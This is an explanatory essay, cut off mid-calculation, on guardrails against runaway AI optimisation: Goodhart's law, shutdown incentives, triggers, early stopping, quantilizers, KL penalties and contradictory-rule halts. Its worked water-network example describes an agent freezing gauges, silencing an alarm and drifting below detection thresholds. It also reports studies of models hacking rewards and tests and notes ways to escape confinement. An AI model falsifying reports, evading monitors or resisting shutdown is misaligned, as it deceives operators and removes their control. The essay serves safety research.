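# Guardrails Against Runaway AI Optimisation: Forced Halts, Physical Grounding and Divided Control

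## What runaway optimisation is and what a guardrail has to do

Runaway optimisation happens when a system pursues a measurable goal so hard that its score keeps rising while the result people wanted stops improving or gets worse. A guardrail is a limit, inside an AI system or around it, that should hold even if the system's goal is wrong. Relief valves on boilers and emergency brakes on lifts work on the same principle. The AI case is harder because the system is searching for ways to score higher, and bypassing the guardrail may be one of them.

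To optimise is to search a set of options for one that a given function scores highly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe most optimisation as a variant of this process. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the word "optimiser" only for a system that runs such a search internally, using an objective represented within the system. A training algorithm qualifies, since it searches through possible settings of a neural network, and so does a route planner. The trained network may or may not qualify, and its behaviour alone is not enough to tell. A designer of guardrails therefore has to allow for intensive search during training, during use, or both.

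The score is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want, as exam marks stand in for learning. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to become a worse measure of the real aim when it is optimised hard. Extreme optimisation is search strong enough to find options far outside the range where anyone has checked that the proxy matches the aim.

### A water network

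Suppose an AI agent runs the pumps for a region's drinking water. (All the numbers are invented.) The tanks hold 10,000 cubic metres. Customers draw 3,000 at night and 7,000 by day, and pumping 1,000 cubic metres costs €12 at night and €20 by day. The water company rewards the agent for keeping the reported tank level between 40% and 90% at the lowest energy cost.

Human operators used to pump evenly round the clock, for €160 a day. A mild search over pumping schedules moves some of the work to the night and cuts the cost to €144. The tank levels swing more widely but stay inside the band. No schedule that keeps the real level in the band day after day costs less than €136.

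A more thorough search covers every command the agent can send, including one that puts the level gauges into maintenance mode. In that mode, the control room keeps receiving the last good reading. If the agent freezes the gauges at dawn, when the tanks are at 85%, it can skip the day's pumping without lowering its score.

| Plan | Pumped at night / by day (m³) | Energy cost | Reported level | Real level |
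|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pumping | 5,000 / 5,000 | €160 | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Mild search | 7,000 / 3,000 | €144 | 45–85% | 45–85% |
| Extreme search | 7,000 / 0 | €84 | 45–85%, frozen at 85% from dawn | 85% at dawn, 15% at dusk |

If the agent repeats the plan, the tanks recover only to 55% by the next dawn and run dry in the late afternoon, while the control room still shows 85%.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

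In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a rewording by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularised.

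Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional form, choosing the options with the highest proxy scores also selects for errors that inflate those scores, so a basketball team chosen for height alone will play a little worse than its height predicts. In the extremal form, the search moves into conditions where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal form, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial form, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty that the authorities paid for dead ones.

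The forms often occur together. Freezing the gauges is causal because it changes the report but not the water, and it is also extremal because the agent finds that option only by searching beyond ordinary pumping schedules. It also resembles a mild form of wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal should measure. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether wireheading is extremal, causal or a separate form.

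They are more definite that, as optimisation gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. Extremal effects can appear suddenly, with little or no sign of them while the search is weak, so passing every test on a modest system is little evidence that a proxy will hold up on a strong one.

Language models have moved along this sequence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as a possible causal case. If good answers tend to be long because they are informative, a learned scorer may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper set the adversarial form aside because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scorer. That reason no longer holds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites tests in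 which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win once legal play looked hopeless.

### How far is too far

As optimisation pressure rises, the proxy score typically keeps climbing while real quality levels off and then falls. This pattern is well documented, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds it across different training methods and model sizes. Something similar happens when models are used without further training. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long control tasks that required keeping a state in balance, much as the water agent must, and reported systematic failures resembling those of a runaway optimiser.

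Optimising a proxy harder can merely waste effort, or it can do damage. Call the proxy M, the true value G, and the gap between them ξ = M − G. Suppose we keep only the top fraction α of options as ranked by M, and let α shrink towards zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap, meaning how common very large gaps are. If very large true values are more common than very large gaps, the remaining options are mostly good and harder search keeps improving the true value, which later work calls the benign case. As the tail of the gap grows heavier, further search becomes useless for the true goal (weak Goodhart) and eventually harmful to it (strong Goodhart). In the water network, further search can do harm because no legitimate schedule costs less than €136, but once the gauges are frozen,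 a plan that pumps nothing also gets a perfect report.

Maier and colleagues base a policy argument on this. They describe two unavoidable gaps, one between what developers intend and the objective they manage to write down, and another between that objective and what the trained model does, since data, computing power and model size are finite. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure the tail of the gap or locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early with a safety margin or by capping the model's capacity.

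The premise about ignorance is hard to dispute, but the rest of the argument is less certain. The results on tails hold for particular families of probability distributions, and the claim that strong Goodhart is the plausible default for general-purpose systems is a judgement that goes beyond those results. The remedy is also hard to apply, because someone who cannot locate the breaking point cannot say how wide a safety margin needs to be. The argument does establish that good results so far are poor evidence that the next increase in optimisation pressure will be safe.

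### Why strong optimisers tend to resist being stopped

An operator who noticed the frozen gauges could switch the agent off. But suppose the company scores the agent over a whole year. If it is switched off in March, it scores nothing from April onwards, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that does not. The same is true of an agent that trades shares or designs drugs, even if none of these agents is hostile to its operators.

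In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) traces this reasoning from Steve Omohundro's 2008 account of "basic AI drives" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of sub-goals that serve almost any final goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of it in 2021. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have those symmetries. The theorem concerns optimal behaviour and does not describe any particular trained system.

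The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards such behaviour, and that the odds of an agent acting to promote its own survival are no better than even. Clark replies that the argument doesn't depend on randomly chosen desires, because stopping early by definition sets back any goal that takes time to achieve. This seems right, though Clark concedes that it establishes only the direction of the incentive. How strong the incentive is, and whether an agent acts on it, are open questions.

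There are exceptions, and some guardrails are designed to create them. An agent that is unsure of its own objective can treat an operator's decision to stop it as evidence about what the objective should be, and so may prefer to defer. The argument also does not apply to an agent whose preferences leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

### The argument that any goal ends badly at the limit

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) extend this reasoning to a much stronger hypothesis, that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They lay out a representative argument for it in four premises.

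1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because notions such as "happiness" and "being alive" resist exact definition.
2. A misspecified goal creates a reason to disrupt the surroundings, since almost anything in them can serve as raw material.
3. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to it long before that, which gives the system a reason to remove them first.
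4. Restrictions on what the system may do will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful one.

Only the last premise directly concerns guardrails. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate it with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper that the order does not cover, or copy its own code to a nearby computer. It could also rub out the chalk, damage its cameras so that it no longer detects the line, or use a technique that nobody had thought of.

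They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and they distinguish it from a forecast because it describes what happens in the limit of arbitrarily strong optimisation. It does not estimate how much optimisation would cause disaster, and the amount required may be unattainable in practice, so a person who doubts that AI is dangerous could consistently accept it. They also doubt that anyone can settle the hypothesis soon, because a model rich enough to represent all four premises may be too complex to analyse, and an experiment would require building the dangerous system.

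Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related theorem about catastrophe in a technical sense, not extinction. It covers an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed goal defined over outcomes. For the result to stay above a safety threshold, the goal must carry at least (1/p) × D bits of information about what its designer really values. Here p is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome it aims for, and D measures how far the threshold lies above the result of optimising an arbitrary goal.

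The strength of this result depends on the numbers chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the arbitrary goal and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to be far higher in realistic cases, because safe outcomes are rarer and each is harder to attain. The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. Its basic form further assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, but a second version relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes.

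Their example resembles the water network. An agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the shutdown thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. In this model the danger comes from the agent's competence, since random behaviour would be fairly harmless.

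The same paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some goal and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than the designer's starting point. The proof does not show how to find that level. As an alternative, Marklund and colleagues suggest continually updating the goal from human feedback while the system runs. Kovarik and colleagues are warier of this because a system trained continually on feedback can come to maximise human approval, which is another proxy.

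### Three families of guardrail and four tests

Proposed guardrails fall into three families, and much of the discussion of them is informal.

One family of guardrails makes the system halt or revert when optimisation becomes extreme. These guardrails need a trigger, which is the measured condition that activates them, and a fallback, which is the state, controller or earlier version that takes over afterwards. Related methods restrain the search from the start. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best one.

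Another family of guardrails ties the goal to the physical world, so that success counts only if it happens there or passes a check there. This defends against frozen gauges and the "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent feed itself whatever observations score best.

The remaining family of guardrails divides control among several parties, both the power to let a system start or act (launch authority) and the power to halt it (stop authority).

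Every guardrail should be tested on whether it trips in time, whether the system gains by defeating it, whether the state after it trips is safe, and whether one event can defeat all its parts.

Suppose the water company installs an alarm that cuts power to the pumps when the reported level drops below 30%. It never trips, because the reported level stays at 85% while the tanks drain. The agent gains by keeping the alarm silent, since a shutdown would reduce its reward, and it already has the command that does this. If the alarm did trip, it would stop the pumps when the tanks most needed filling. A better fallback would hand the pumps to a simple controller that refills the tanks. Adding more alarms doesn't help if they all read the same gauges. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. A mechanical float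 switch, wired to the refill controller and out of the agent's reach, would respond to the actual water level.

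## Deciding when optimisation has become extreme

A trigger needs a quantity that someone can measure while the system runs, so it cannot use the gap between the proxy and the true goal. Practical triggers use quantities such as the electricity a task consumes, a sudden rise in the expected score, or the distance between the system's behaviour and behaviour that people already trust. (The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has proposed monitoring the system's capabilities instead.) Each of these quantities is itself a proxy, which the system may have an incentive to game.

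### An inventory of triggers

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for confining an AI system and arranges them in layers, like the safety systems of a nuclear power plant. In a reactor, detectors register a rising flow of neutrons and release neutron-absorbing rods before the chain reaction can damage the controls. Turchin wants equally early detection for AI and lists ten possible triggers. Here is how each would fare against the water agent's plan to freeze its gauges.

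| Trigger | What sets it off | Does freezing the gauges set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Value change | The system's goal changes | No, the goal stays the same |
| Subgoals | A suspicious step in a readable plan | Yes, if someone thought to watch for gauge commands |
| Deliberation | Suspicious content in the system's reasoning | Only if the reasoning mentions the trick |
| Pattern change | Unusual internal activity, as judged by a neural network | Possibly |
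| Resource growth | Rising use of energy or memory | No, one command is enough |
| Source code | An attempt to read or change the system's own code | No |
| False baits | An attempt to take a planted shortcut to more power | Only if the gauge command is itself a decoy |
| Expected utility | A way to do dramatically better | Yes, the daily cost drops from €144 to €84 |
| World model | An extreme change in the system's picture of the world | Probably not |
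| Checksum | Code that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint | No |

The list does poorly here because Turchin designed it mainly to catch self-improvement and the "treacherous turn", when a system begins to work against its owners. An over-optimised proxy involves no such turn, as Turchin acknowledges, because the system is still pursuing the goal it was given.

A monitor could read the system's reasoning, which would help if it revealed the trick, or ask the model directly whether a plan is harmful. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that language models rate the harm in a scenario much as people do, yet many still choose the harmful option when it serves an operational goal. The model's answer is therefore useful, but the monitor that receives it should have the power to halt the plan, since the model may not act on it.

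### Compute, time and energy

Turchin also suggests limiting the time, energy and number of calculations a system may spend on one problem, with an alarm if it exceeds any limit. These quantities are attractive because a meter outside the system can measure them.

Optimisation pressure is easiest to track in best-of-N sampling, where a model produces N candidate answers and a scorer picks the highest-rated one. A larger N takes more computation and makes it more likely that the winner was picked because of a scoring error. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that if the errors follow a bell curve, the average error in the winner's score grows without limit as N rises. The same faulty scorer still rates the winner above an ordinary answer almost every time.

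The natural place for an alarm is the point past which more search lowers the true reward, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the hacking threshold. The paper also shows that N alone doesn't reveal this threshold, because as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start.

How a system chooses among its candidates also matters. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot-control models that chose among 75 candidate actions. Without any selection, the rate of safe task completion was 43.8%. Some settings that spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates raised it by 8 to 9 percentage points. Spreading the choice very widely lost most of that gain, a difference that measuring compute would not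 have detected.

Training budgets have a similar problem. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the proxy score to about 0.9 within about 50 steps, well into the range where the model was exploiting its scorer. Training restricted to updates along a single trusted direction did not reach that range in 400 steps, though the model also had less room to adapt. An alarm at step 100 would therefore have come too late in the first run and earlier than necessary in the second.

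A resource limit is still worth having as a low-effort backstop against very long searches, but it does not protect against harmful shortcuts that are easy to find.

### Jumps in the score

A sudden improvement is a better clue, and it has helped researchers catch a problem at least once. *ARES-LSHADE* (2026) describes a search algorithm, developed with the help of a language model, that won on all 24 problems of a benchmark. The algorithm had started its search from positions that the benchmark's data files listed as minima. The researchers caught this before submission, partly because the perfect score was striking enough to make them check, and they call the catch fortunate.

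Subtler cheating is harder to spot. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three frontier models write faster code for graphics processors across 22 tasks, with no prompt asking them to cheat. Of the 53 winning programs, 16 had an advantage that did not carry over to settings outside the test. Some of these cases were ordinary overfitting or benign, but winning programs repeatedly detected the test configuration and ran fast on it, while being slow or silently wrong elsewhere. All 53 had won on the visible score, so that score could not separate the good programs from the bad ones. Gallego recommends also measuring performance on hidden settings, but warns that this works only if the system can't list all the possible settings in advance.

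*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds the same ambiguity during RLVR, a form of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. With an imperfect checker, acceptance rose while correctness fell in some training runs, and both rose together in others, so acceptance alone would have suggested progress in both cases. When audits covered a larger share of the bad answers that the checker would accept, the final rate of such answers fell nearly to zero.

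An agent that knows about a jump trigger can also stay below it. In the water network, a cost of €84 a day is an obvious warning, since no schedule costs less than €136 unless the gauges are falsified. But the agent could pump 7,000 cubic metres at night and 2,700 by day, at a cost of €138, and falsify the gauges only slightly. The tanks would lose 3% of their capacity each day. Starting from the mild plan's low point of 45%, they would run dry at dusk on the fifteenth day, without a suspicious jump on any day.

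### Slow drift in long tasks

Language models can drift like this without any falsified readings. Pihlakas and Kuriakose built the BioBlue tests around four kinds of task: harvesting a resource without exhausting it, holding one quantity near a target, holding two quantities near their targets, and dividing effort between two goals that each have diminishing returns. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, ten times on each task, for 100 steps each time. At every step the model received the current state and its reward, and in tasks with a target, overshooting it lowered the reward.

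Both models largely succeeded with one target. With two targets, they often did well for a while and then began pushing one quantity ever higher. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within single digits of their targets for about 40 steps. It then started adding three or four units of one of them at nearly every step, and by step 98 that quantity was 229 units too high. In another run, the additions grew to 325 units a step, and the quantity ended about 11,000 units too high.

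The task with two open-ended goals went wrong in a similar way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked only on the first goal from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably but didn't eliminate the failures.

These results illustrate a failure pattern but don't measure how common it is, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected extracts from the runs without overall failure rates. Some runs went well to the end. The cause is also uncertain. One of their hypotheses is that a model increasingly copies its own recent actions, and another is that it falls back on maximisation when confused. Simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was far from full. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta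 Gupta point to similar behaviour in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs there that derailed, with no clear link to a full context window.

BioBlue is useful for designing triggers because it includes a target. In the 229-unit run, an alarm set at 20 units above target would have tripped within about ten steps of the change, although each individual action looked ordinary. A goal with an acceptable range therefore provides a threshold for the trigger, unlike a goal where higher is always better. The trigger works only if the measurement is trustworthy, and it has to stay active for the whole task.

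### Early stopping and the angle between two rewards

People set most of these thresholds by judgement, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives one mathematically for agents in environments with finitely many states and actions.

The argument is geometric. A policy, meaning a complete rule for choosing actions, can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This makes every policy a point in a space with many dimensions, and together the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. After removing any part of the rewards that no policy can affect, the proxy and the true reward are two directions with an angle between them. An angle of zero means that they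 rank all policies identically.

Training starts inside the gemstone and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90°, the true reward also rises. When the path hits a face, it can only follow the surface in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lead away from the true reward. At each new face the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so the same amount of change in behaviour adds less and less proxy reward.

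Karwowski and colleagues use these diminishing returns as the trigger. The designer supplies an angle θ, the largest that the angle between proxy and true reward could be. Let φ be the angle between the path's current direction and the proxy. Some true reward within θ of the proxy will fall along this path if φ + θ is more than 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to the cosine of φ, so the condition for stopping becomes

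gain in proxy reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

and training stops before the first step that meets it. If θ is 30°, then sin θ is 0.5, and training stops when a unit of change yields less than half of what it would yield by moving straight in the proxy's direction.

If the bound on the angle is correct, this rule prevents the true reward from falling, whichever of the allowed rewards is the true one. When returns diminish steadily, no other stopping point on the same path has a better worst case. Overestimating θ only stops training too soon, but underestimating it removes the guarantee, and the outcome can then be as bad as with no stopping rule.

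Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, and collected 30,400 data points. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping, and in none with it. The researchers had constructed both rewards, so they could calculate the angle, which designers of real systems can't do.

Early stopping lost a lot of reward, between 10% and 44% on average depending on the type and size of the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. The rule halts as soon as any allowed true reward would fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. In about four experiments out of five, there was no drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

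The exact calculation is infeasible for large environments, and estimates from sample runs can be noisy and computationally demanding. The designer also has to find θ, perhaps by asking experts to judge the true quality of some of the system's behaviour. The estimate of θ then depends heavily on which examples they judge. In the water network, ordinary pumping schedules would make the proxy look excellent, because the reported level equals the real one on those schedules.

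*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies this sampling problem in language models. An automated judge can agree with experts on typical answers but overrate a few rare ones, and optimisation will push the model towards those. On a clinical note-writing task and a test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels for typical answers did not stop the reward hacking. Using labels for answers closer to those an optimised model would produce reduced it. Anyone estimating θ should probably sample in the same way.

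### Quantilizers

Early stopping limits how far training goes, while a quantilizer limits each choice a system makes and so needs no alarm. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California.

1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, for example the actions people would take in this situation, weighted by how likely they are to take each one.
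2. Rank those actions by their expected score on the proxy.
3. Keep only the top fraction q of the distribution. If q is 0.01, this is the best 1%.
4. Choose at random from what remains, keeping the original relative weights.

Setting q to 1 gives plain imitation. As q approaches zero, the quantilizer comes to pick the highest-scoring action that the trusted distribution contains.

The safety property follows from the third step. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any remaining action by at most 1/q. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times that of using the baseline, for any non-negative cost, including costs nobody thought to write down. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of at most 10 times the baseline cost when q is 0.1 and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. It adds that no other strategy does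 better under this kind of limit on cost.

Suppose one baseline action in a million is disastrous. With q = 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 per decision. That may be acceptable once, but over 10,000 independent decisions at that bound, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

Imitating the baseline for the same 10,000 decisions would carry a risk of about 1%, so the number of decisions matters as much as q. Turchin makes a similar calculation for powerful AI in general. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error, the chance of avoiding any such error over 1,000 uses is about 90%. He advises using such a system rarely and giving routine work to narrower tools.

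MIRI also acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a reasonably efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

The other weak point is the baseline. Suppose the water company's operators freeze the gauges and skip pumping on one day in 10,000, during repairs. This is the cheapest plan on record, so it ranks at the top, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could choose it as often as one day in 100. The quantilizer would never choose this plan if the operators never used it, but for the same reason it will never choose an excellent schedule that no operator would have tried.

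Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee is useful. If the proxy can only overrate actions, and the flaws it misses lower the human demonstrators' true performance by at most k on average, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. *When to use quantilization* defends the second condition intuitively, on the grounds that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the proxy can overrate actions only by a limited amount but underrate them without limit, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, quantilization offers no guarantee.

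Carey tried the method on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it every time. The hopping robot earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, so it leaned and fell over. The quantilizers did better than these maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained quantilizers only approximated the mathematical ideal, which may partly explain the weaker results.

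### Distance from a trusted baseline

Developers of language models commonly use a looser version of the same idea. They let training change the model's behaviour but penalise it for moving away from a baseline, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the baseline, averaged over the actions that the new policy takes. This average, measured in nats, is how much evidence an observer would gain, on average, that the new policy is acting and not the baseline. Designers can penalise the divergence, cap it or set an alarm to go off when it gets too high.

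A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most about 4.6 nats (ln 100) from its baseline, but a policy that meets this KL limit does not necessarily meet the quantilizer's limit on how much more likely any action can become. The KL limit applies only to an average, so it can permit an enormous increase in the probability of a few rare actions.

Even a KL penalty that works as intended leaves some decisions entirely to the proxy. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, starts from the known formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

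new probability ∝ baseline probability × exp(proxy score ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If two outputs are equally likely under the baseline, the one with the higher proxy score always becomes more likely, even if it is worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how far this can go when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the baseline's chance of producing an output that scores above t is 1/t². One output in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in 100 raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a distance of only 0.08 nats. A policy that aims for scores above a million, and gets them one time in 100,000, achieves the same gain at a distance of about 0.00015 nats. Pushed further, the distance shrinks towards zero, while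 the average proxy score can be as high as one likes. If those scores are errors, the true value need be no better than the baseline's. An alarm on KL divergence would stay silent. (A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make the one-in-a-million outputs no more common than 1 in 10,000.)

Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty works when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. They also found that two open reward models, the learned scorers used in this kind of training, were consistent with light tails. A deliberate search for inputs with inflated scores turned up little. Using the best input it found in 1% of answers would require more than 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

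So their theorem is a warning about other sources of reward and does not describe a failure in the models they tested. They also note that training may never find the bad policies and that capping the reward rules them out. But they expect errors in practice to be related to true quality, so their reassuring theorem does not cover real systems either. Capping the reward is an easy precaution, particularly where the proxy, such as trading profit, has no natural ceiling.

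Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find a different weakness, in the baseline itself. A language model trained to predict human text only imitates the people who wrote that text. Suppose those people would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it is unsure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will also take the action 1% of the time, so its distance from the imitator is zero even though its distance from the people is infinite.

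The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator can't rule out that people would do something simple but unusual in unfamiliar circumstances, so it gives that behaviour some probability. The agent can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to a high-reward plan with only a modest, one-off increase in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on this increase for an idealised imitator. The limit depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe, and more training data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

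One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the baseline. The agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments). It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which made mutual silence a safe way to score. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, and staying silent after that used almost none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another model, compared transcripts and judged the untrained baseline better than the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

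A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would consist of a teacher repeatedly ignoring remarks like the student's. If they are right, the agent had moved further from real people's behaviour than its distance from Mixtral indicated. Longer conversations on the same total budget lowered the average distance per token, yet the agent was silent just as often at 10 nats and more often at 20. An alarm should therefore track the total distance over a task, because the average can fall without the behaviour improving.

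The experiment shows an agent using a small KL budget to escape an imitative baseline. It does not confirm the theorem, which concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could build, and the authors acknowledge that Mixtral and their training process were too weak for a direct test. KL divergence is still better than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues prove that if total variation distance, another common measure, is used instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that best serve the flawed goal, even if the baseline is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

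The proposed fix is a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, so it never takes an action that one of them rules out. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a limit on distance from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on distance from the real person.

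Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model. In theory, the requests for help become rare over time, but they may never stop. In an extreme case, the imitator rules out every action, and the system does nothing unless a person or fallback controller is ready to take over.

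## Halting a system through contradictory or unanswerable rules

One informal proposal would deliberately make a system run out of permitted actions, as can happen to a cautious imitator by accident. The designer writes rules that the system can satisfy together in ordinary operation but not at extremes. If the system optimises hard enough to reach those extremes, it enters a logical deadlock, in which its rules permit no action, and it stops.

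At its best, the proposal has two advantages over an alarm. The system has no separate detector to disable, because the halt follows from the same rules that govern its everyday work. The designer also doesn't have to foresee which harmful plan the system will find, and only has to make the rules conflict before the system reaches the dangerous region. The halt would then work even if the goal were badly wrong, as long as the system always puts its rules before its goal and does nothing when no action is permitted.

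### From Asimov's robots to philosophical landmines

The idea goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942). Asimov's robots must not harm people or stand by while people come to harm. They must also obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium for their failing life-support system. They give the order casually, which weakens its force, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's self-protection because the robot was expensive to build.

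The selenium pool is dangerous to robots. At a certain distance the order and the danger balance, and Speedy runs in circles around the pool, ignoring orders to return. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by risking his life in the heat, so that the law against letting people come to harm overrides the other two.

Nobody in the story designed this conflict as a safeguard, and it would make a poor one. Speedy keeps moving instead of stopping, and the people who depend on the robot nearly die.

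Turchin proposes something similar as a weapon, using "philosophical landmines", which are paradoxes and unsolvable problems that might halt or slow an AI by requiring endless thought or making every action seem pointless. Turchin classes them as a last-chance measure against a system that has already escaped, alongside a "wireheading bomb" that would stop it by giving it maximum reward. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) lists 16 landmines, including why anything exists at all, whether any final goal has a meaning, and whether actions matter if everything possible exists somewhere.

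A landmine can work only on a system that considers the question relevant, won't act until it has an answer, and has no limit on its thinking time. Few systems meet all three conditions. A language model asked why anything exists writes a few paragraphs and ends its reply. In his list, Turchin also invites the AI to explain why it has decided to ignore these problems, which gives it an easy way to avoid answering them.

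A paradoxical order has the same weakness. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives the example "Disobey this order", which a system cannot carry out because obeying would mean disobeying. The example shows only that some orders are impossible to follow, though Haider takes it as a sign that control by explicit commands is flawed in principle. A system that receives such an order can discard it and carry on.

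### Three rules for the water network

Contradictory rules are a more serious proposal because they could govern every action a system takes. Suppose the water company gives its agent three rules that take priority over saving money.

- **Tank rule:** never let the tanks fall below 40%.
- **Supply rule:** never withhold water from customers.
- **Pumping rule:** never pump more than 5,000 cubic metres by day, to protect the wells.

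At dawn the tanks stand at 85%, or 8,500 cubic metres. If customers draw D cubic metres during the day, the most that can remain at dusk is

8,500 + 5,000 − D.

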